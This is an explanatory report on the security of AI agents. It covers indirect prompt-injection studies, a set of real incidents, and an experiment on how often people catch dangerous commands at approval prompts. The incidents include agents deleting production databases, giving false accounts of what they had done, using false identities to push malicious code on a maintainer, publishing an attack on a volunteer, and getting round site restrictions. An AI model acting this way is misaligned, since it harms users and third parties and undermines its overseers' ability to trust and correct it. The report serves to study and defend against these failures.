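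Tools and "skills" written by third parties raise a different problem. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent is supposed to follow to do a particular job, so a filter that removed the instructions would remove the skill itself. Someone who installs a skill from an unknown author, usually without reading the file, lets that author influence everything the agent does with it.

When several agents share a job, text that misled one can reach another as a message from a trusted partner. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite the ConVerse benchmark, which embeds malicious requests in plausible conversations between agents. Agents gave away private information up to 88% of the time and let an attacker breach security up to 60% of the time. The person who started the job may never see the message that caused the harm, because it passed between two agents.

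Long unattended runs make each of these problems worse. The agent reads more outside material, and text planted at an early step can remain and affect many later ones. The agent also has time to finish an irreversible action before anyone looks. For example, an owner who checks only at the end of the day could find a dozen fraudulent payments, the first of which they might have stopped if they had been approving each one.

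### A competition to hijack agents without leaving a clue

The best public evidence on how often such attacks work comes from a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize fund. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded.

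Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant control one piece of the material it would read. The attack success rate, here the share of all attempts that met the contest's conditions, differed between three settings:

| Setting | What the agent did | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Used connected services for shopping, healthcare, finance and the home | 18 | 4.82% |
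| Computer use | Operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | Ran commands and changed code in software projects | 15 | 2.51% |

No model withstood every attack, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how each company trains its models than on their capability.

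In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from its user. A program checked for the action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply. In seven other scenarios only the action counted, and in two only the reply. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and a successful attack made the agent mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

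The published rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in only about 24% of such cases, so its published 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. It is somewhat reassuring that Opus 4.5's reply usually failed the check after a harmful action, because a user might then have seen a sign that something was wrong.

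Someone who reads only the final report has no such protection against an attack that passes both checks. The model that followed the planted text also wrote the report, so the report is not independent evidence of what happened. Reading it more carefully would not help, because nothing in it looks wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often judged work by skimming the agent's summary, which fails when an attacker has influenced that summary. To detect the attack, the owner would have to check the mailbox itself or read the log of tool calls, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complex for most people to inspect effectively.

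The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants saw the conversation that led up to the agent's turn and knew exactly which action they had to produce, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out. The organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and in a later test one model was slightly more resistant to attack with reasoning on. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

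That seems to overstate how secure the agents are, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners whose experiments failed. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a skilled attacker would probably do better than the average. The number of successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model, yet at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

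Successful attacks often worked on more than one model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who gets past the strongest model can therefore expect to reuse the same attack against others, without knowing which model a victim's agent runs on.

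### Why a filter cannot decide whether a request is legitimate

Many companies add a filter that scans incoming text for signs of an attack before the agent acts on it. This works best when attacks look different from ordinary messages, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the more dangerous attacks will look like ordinary messages. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the approval is real. An honest email and a fraudulent one can be identical, so scanning the text can't tell them apart.

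Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's test results may go to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer. The relevant questions are who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be passed on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. For an agent, the last question is about delegation, meaning what the user has authorised it to do, and the email does not contain the answer.

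One test used pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the agent already had authority to reply, and in the other, the sender made an ordinary request. Two filters from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was a little unfair, because Meta had trained the filters to spot typical attack phrases and the emails contained none. But even a perfect score would not have been enough, because whether the agent should reply depended on the user's request. It should have replied to both versions if the user had asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user had asked only for a summary.

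Training the model did not solve the problem either. When asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 still replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to more than 85%. In a separate test with 4,300 attacks written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of the attacks, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results show that training against familiar attacks can leave a model worse at judging what its user has allowed and less likely to warn the user. Both are older open models, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

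The general argument has a simple mathematical core. Take two situations that look the same to the agent. In one the department head has approved the refund, and in the other a thief has made up the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. Since the agent has the same evidence in both situations, p must be the same too, and so

P(refuses the genuine request) + P(pays the thief) = (1 − p) + p = 1

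When an agent can't distinguish a thief's payment request from a genuine one, making it more cautious reduces payments to thieves but increases refusals of genuine requests by the same amount. No filter or training method can reduce the total error while the requests remain indistinguishable.

The argument depends on whether the agent remains unable to tell the genuine request from the false one. The agent could check the accounting system for a record of the approval, require a digital signature or ask the user, and any of these might separate the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say their proof does not establish that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist. They expect attackers to keep finding claims that the available checks don't cover. This supports the "may" in their title, but not the stronger conclusion that every agent must fall for attacks. An agent that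 never pays based on an unverified email is safe from this fraud, but it delays some honest people's refunds.

A human clerk cannot judge the refund email from its text alone either, but can phone the department head to check. An agent can also pause and ask, though each question reduces the autonomy its user wanted and adds to the prompts that people already approve without reading.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested a persistent attacker. They had an AI model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. The assistant's user had not authorised it to send anything. The original emails got it to send a reply in 0.67% of cases. With up to 15 tries in each of three runs, the attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by supplying false evidence of the user's permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4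 63.3% of the time. The attacking model had seen the assistant's standing instructions, which an outsider might not, but the jump from 0.67% to 96.7% is a good reason to be cautious about any low rate measured with a fixed set of attacks.

### How well the newest models resist

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, attacks on a browsing agent without added safeguards succeeded 80.41% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but once in 148 tests against Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026. For agents that operate a computer, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 17.8% to 0.43%.

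The trend continued through the year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results released with the model in July, lists prompt injection among the areas where the model's safety as an agent improved most. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on its browsing agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports gains in a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, too.

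These results are evidence against the idea that agents will always be easy to hijack. They come mostly from one company's tests of its own models, though, and finding no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing methods at random, and Anthropic itself says that human researchers consistently outdo automated systems at finding creative new attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in showing that the danger remains, but its tests use long, complex office tasks, which are closer to the work that companies want agents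 to do.

A low rate per attempt can also grow quickly when attackers try again. In a Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 gave in to 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of series of ten and 63% of series of a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

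1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4.7%, this formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed early in others. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from repeated attempts on one target, but the measured 63% after a hundred attempts is still bad for a model that stopped more than 95% of first attempts.

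Even when attackers don't target anyone in particular, a low success rate can produce many successful attacks if agents read enough documents. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents a day, one of which contains planted instructions, and such attacks succeed 0.5% of the time. Its user would suffer a successful attack about once every 200 days, and might reasonably decide that the agent is worth the risk. But across a million such users, there would be about 5,000 successful attacks a day. Making the model a hundred times more resistant would still leave 50 a day. The harm from each would depend on what the agent could reach and how soon somebody noticed.

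## What has gone wrong in real use, and could a human have stopped it?

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes.

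PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the following day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a key to Railway's systems and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's software interface carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring anyone to confirm it. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

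The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of the bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What the hosting company said

Railway recovered the database in full, according to Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In this account, Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane confirms the recovery. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.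 The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggested, though his customers still had a weekend of emergency work.

The two sides also disagree about the key. Crane says that every Railway key had full permissions and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower keys, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which to pick when creating one. They agree that this key gave far more access than the job needed, and that the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway had built a 48-hour delay for people who deleted volumes through its website, so that they could change their minds, and it has since added the same delay to that interface.

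Nobody at PocketOS had a real chance to stop the deletion. Crane complains that Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and he doesn't mention an approval prompt from Cursor either. Nine seconds is too short for someone to notice and interrupt a mistake, so only a pause before the deletion would have helped.

It is harder to say whether a person would have used that pause well. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't indicate that it held live data. A developer who assumed that everything in the staging environment was safe to delete might have approved it. But the request was recognisably for a deletion, which the task didn't call for, and that should have been enough for a careful reader to stop and ask. The better opportunity came earlier, when PocketOS created the key, but by Crane's account nobody there knew how much it could do, so Passi and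 Singh's first condition for oversight, adequate knowledge, was missing before the agent started.

Computing reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS as much as its suppliers. They are partly right, since PocketOS left a powerful key in a file the agent could open. But either a narrower key or a delay on Railway's side would have limited the damage without relying on anyone to be alert.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

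PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor had its own. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession. The list shows that written rules failed to prevent the deletion, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The model composed the explanation afterwards in response to a question, and even a fluent explanation may not match what led to the deletion.

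In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted production data belonging to a user named Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had trusted the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would now automatically separate development databases from production ones.

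### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Incidents like these make the news because a business nearly lost everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also covers more ordinary cases. It draws on 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused damage. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

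Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompts did not tell the user enough to make a decision. The two groups total 111, so six reports belong to both.

Nobody reviewed the agent's actions in the 80 reports, so we can't use them to judge how well people do this. Zhong and colleagues think these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

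The 31 reports are more troubling for anyone who relies on approval prompts. A prompt normally shows the command the agent wants to run, but the same command can have very different effects depending on what it triggers. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. However carefully users read the prompt, they would still have to open the script and understand it to know what they were approving, and few people will do that for a step that looks harmless.

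It would be unfair to blame the user for all 105. The software around the model contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and the model itself to 168 (many reports have several causes). In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in tools did not apply to its shell commands, so a user who clicked "deny" would reasonably think a file was safe when the agent could still reach it through the shell.

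In 56 reports, the agent also failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the software had condensed a long session to save space, and the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. A user who told the agent at the start never to touch a certain folder could still be relying on that rule hours after it had been lost. This is a particular problem for anyone who sets limits beforehand and then rarely watches the agent work.

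### How often did anyone notice?

Zhong and colleagues also examined what happened after the damage in the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Where a report gave the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. It apologised in 21%, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. Where the outcome was known, about 40% of cases ended in some permanent loss.

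Among reports that record whether and when users realised something was wrong, they realised at once in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8%. These figures almost certainly overstate how observant users are, because someone who doesn't notice that a file is missing won't report it. The cases that users never noticed are known only because security researchers wrote about them, and they typically involve an agent sending someone's passwords or keys elsewhere.

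Such leaks are a typical aim of prompt injection, which played a part in 21 of the 290 reports. The planted instructions came from project files, web pages and GitHub discussions, and led agents to leak secrets or give an attacker lasting access to the computer. The collection mixes real harm with attacks that researchers demonstrated, so the 21 reports don't necessarily represent 21 victims. In 130 reports, the agent took a wrong action without outside interference. That is a good reason to take plain mistakes seriously, but poor evidence that attacks are rare, because owners are more likely to notice a deleted project than a copied password.

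### A maintainer who refused

The clearest case of a person stopping an agent comes from a test that went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the capabilities of advanced models, was measuring how well agents could work their way through a simulated network in a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents access to the open internet, so the conditions differed from ordinary public use.

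AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

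This maintainer was in a better position than most people who answer approval prompts. Red Sky Alliance notes that GitHub holds its automatic checks on a newcomer's proposal until a maintainer approves them, so nothing would happen until a person decided. The maintainer also knew the project and had no stake in the agent finishing its task, whereas a user who gives an agent a task wants it finished, and a prompt delays that. People also give a stranger's proposal less benefit of the doubt than a request from an agent they are using themselves.

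One refusal offers little reassurance. AISI says the margin in several of these cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's staff were in a weaker position than the maintainer. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to see it as it happened, so it could go unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of the 28th, a general security alarm flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Once alerted, the team looked at what the agent had been doing and shut down every run within an hour.

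A separate incident with the same model suggests what can happen when no one has to approve an agent's actions. In one of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code that programmers can install. Red Sky Alliance reports that the software ran on 15 real systems within an hour. PyPI doesn't require a person to approve new packages, so no one had the maintainer's role. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this incident and three others. In all four, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

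### Did the agent know that the people were real?

AISI gives several reasons for its agents' behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But the error can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

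At first, AISI could not establish whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later placed the model in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

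In a case like this, a reviewer who checks an agent by reading its reasoning would find an incorrect argument that the action was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring more difficult. One of the developers' shortcuts, comparing an agent's work with its stated reasons, might turn up no contradiction.

### Refusing one action does not stop the next

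A maintainer's refusal also covers only what the maintainer controls. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a volunteer maintainer's account of working on Matplotlib, charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received so much poor code from agents that it began requiring every new contribution to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026 an agent submitted code under the name MJ Rathbun, and the volunteer rejected it under this policy.

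The agent then published an article attacking the volunteer's character. He believes it acted autonomously and was trying to shame him into accepting the code. Matplotlib's human review worked as intended and kept the code out, but the volunteer had no control over what the agent posted elsewhere. Only whoever was running the agent could have prevented the article, and he didn't know who that was at the time.

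The case rests mainly on the account of the person the agent attacked, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of an agent's behaviour its owner directed. The problem would be much the same however much the owner directed, because a volunteer who had never agreed to supervise this agent had to refuse it and suffered the consequences.

### A false tip to the police

In the last case, no one was in a position to refuse the agent's action. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the agent filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

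The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after the agent sent the tip. Anthropic had taken more than two months to discover it, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). When the police searched the site's records, they found the tip marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

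The harm was therefore slight, but Anthropic can't take credit for that. A more convincing tip might have got through and wasted detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope. The police pointed out in their statement that these cases involve real victims, and asked technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information.

The tip was part of a wider disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In Fortune, Anthropic in effect attributed most of this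 to persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can do little to check the company's judgement of its own model.

An approval prompt before each submission could have stopped the false tip, because anyone who saw a murder tip about to go to the police would have known to refuse it. But Anthropic was having a model generate and perform tasks automatically, and requiring a person to approve each form would have defeated much of the purpose. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company has instead cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without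 that access, an agent can't submit a tip to a real police site, so no one needs to approve each form.

### Where the human stood

| Case | Human review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Missing: nobody had to confirm the deletion | Live database deleted, later recovered |
| File damage, 80 reports | Missing: the user had allowed actions in advance | Varied; some losses permanent |
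| File damage, 31 reports | Failed: prompts did not show what a command would do | Varied; some losses permanent |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Worked: a maintainer refused the code | Malicious code kept out |
| Malicious software on PyPI | Missing: publication needed no approval | Ran on 15 real systems |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Worked for the code; the volunteer had no control over the article | Code kept out, article published |
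| False police tip, July 2026 | Missing: nobody approved the form | Tip sent, marked as spam |

More of these cases lacked human review than had a review that failed. Even so, they don't show that adding a person would have prevented most of the harm. The two people who refused were experienced maintainers judging code for projects they knew, whereas the person added to a case like PocketOS would often be a busy user looking at a cryptic command. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are better evidence of how that user's review might go than the two refusals are.

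Public incidents also can't show how often agents cause harm or how often people prevent it, because the public record doesn't count either the failures or the opportunities for failure. Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 97 involve Claude Code and 37 involve Cursor. This difference doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may have more users, or users who are more likely to report problems on GitHub, where most of the reports came from.

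A company with complete records can still miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

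AISI's figures come closest to a rate because the number of runs is known. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. But Red Sky Alliance notes that AISI describes its figure as a count, not a rate. This is reasonable because the safeguards were off, the task was sometimes misconfigured, and the runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

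Public records can also be out of date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident database that includes an AI-written summary of the PocketOS case. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss but does not mention that Railway recovered the data. Someone adding up losses from such entries would count this one as permanent.

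The largest gap in the incident records is cases where a reviewer prevented harm. When a person approves a disastrous action, there is an incident to report, but when a person recognizes a dangerous request and denies it, usually nothing happens that anyone would report. If somebody at PocketOS had seen the request to delete a volume and refused it, the case would not be in any database.

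## How often do people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it?

Incident records rarely include requests that people refused, so researchers have to plant dangerous ones to measure how often people stop them. Many writers on agent security assume people would do well on such a test.

In their August 2026 literature survey, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari call human authorisation "a highly reliable security mechanism" but say it reduces scalability. They rate the effectiveness of six kinds of defence, and only human oversight gets "Very High". Sandboxes and other limits on a running agent get "High". *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly says human approval provides "ultimate guardrails" for high-stakes actions, but warns that automation bias leads people to miss subtle malicious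 actions and that attackers can hide a harmful request among harmless ones.

The rating has little evidence behind it. Hossain and colleagues cite two works when they call human approval reliable. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025) is about building and managing agents as dependable services, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) is about how a user can prove that an agent acts on their behalf. Neither is about how often a reviewer catches a bad request. Hossain and colleagues also say that human oversight depends on the operator noticing subtle changes in the agent's reasoning, and they admit that this is not always possible. That limitation seems inconsistent with the highest rating in the table.

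The claim is partly true because an approval prompt reliably makes the agent wait, and at PocketOS even a short wait would have been better than none. But someone then has to answer the prompt, and it stops a dangerous command only if that person rejects it.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct test so far of how people respond to approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects.

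Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each tester's decision.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer, which stopped 937 (89%) of them.

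The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

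Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Based on these figures, keeping every session short would raise the catch rate to about 17%. The rate might rise further if people also stopped expecting prompts to be pointless, since some testers may have learned to click through them long before the study.

### What the person added to the automated reviewer

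A natural response is to use both reviewers, so that each catches some of what the other misses. Anthropic published enough to check how well this would have worked. It reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the automated reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
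|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person to every decision would have raised the rate by about half a percentage point.

The main reason is simply that the testers caught so little. But their few catches were also in the wrong place. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught (137 of 937), where a second refusal was unnecessary, and only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). In general, the chance that a dangerous command gets past both reviewers is

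P(both miss) = P(automated reviewer misses) × P(person misses, given that the automated reviewer missed)

In the experiment this comes to 0.110 × 0.948, or about 10.4%. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, the second factor would have been the testers' overall miss rate of 0.864, and the product about 9.5%. Testers would then have caught about 16 of the 116 commands instead of six (5.2%). With so few catches, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but a gap as large as the one between 5.2% and 14.6% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

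Errors overlap like this when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. The tester and the automated reviewer both judged the command, so one whose wording made the damage less obvious was likely to get past both. The automated reviewer's 89% also depends on the danger being visible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested commands whose text did not reveal the harm they would do, and 62.7% of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with the same product's automated reviewer switched on.

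A second reviewer adds more if they know something the first does not. A shop owner might know that a folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, which no model could tell from the command to delete it. The testers had no such knowledge because the projects weren't theirs, so the experiment may understate how much users can add when reviewing commands on their own computers, at least for the requests they read.

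### How far the 13.6% carries

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. If a command would wipe a machine that belongs to the study, a tester might not consider it a mistake to approve it. This probably lowered the catch rate, and it is the best reason to expect real users to catch more dangerous commands.

How much better is uncertain, because many developers with something to lose also say they don't look closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, about half of whom worked with confidential code and 38% with live production systems. It asked about seven types of action, including destructive commands, access to personal data and changes to production settings. 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading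 passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who reported none). Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, though the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

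The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, and a developer who only glances at a prompt might still notice a disastrous command, so it can't establish a catch rate for real work. But it makes it hard to believe that the 13.6% catch rate would rise to something like 90% if people were approving commands on their own files. Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic also found unrequested serious harm more than twice as often with manual approval as with auto mode, although the people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways.

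Other features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many dangerous commands in real use look routine, like the setup scripts in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Every session also contained a dangerous prompt, while real users seldom see one and so have more time to come to believe that prompts don't matter. The testers also knew their work was being evaluated, which may have made them somewhat more careful.

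The effect of the choice of testers is less clear. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while its chart caption, as quoted by Willison (2026), calls them "paid developers". The article does not break the results down by experience. If many testers seldom used a command line, some may have read the dangerous command without understanding it, and 13.6% would underestimate how often experienced programmers catch one.

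The experiment also covers only one kind of request, a permission prompt for a technical command. People treat other requests differently. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than permission prompts. The catch rate could be much higher for payments, because a shop owner doesn't need programming knowledge to find "Pay £640 to a new account" odd. It could also be lower if the payment looks right except for one digit in the account number.

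The 13.6% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without this false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6%, d′ would be zero, and the 143 refusals would show no ability to recognise danger. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the automated reviewer in this test. A reviewer that blocked far too many harmless commands would have scored just as well, although its users would soon have noticed.

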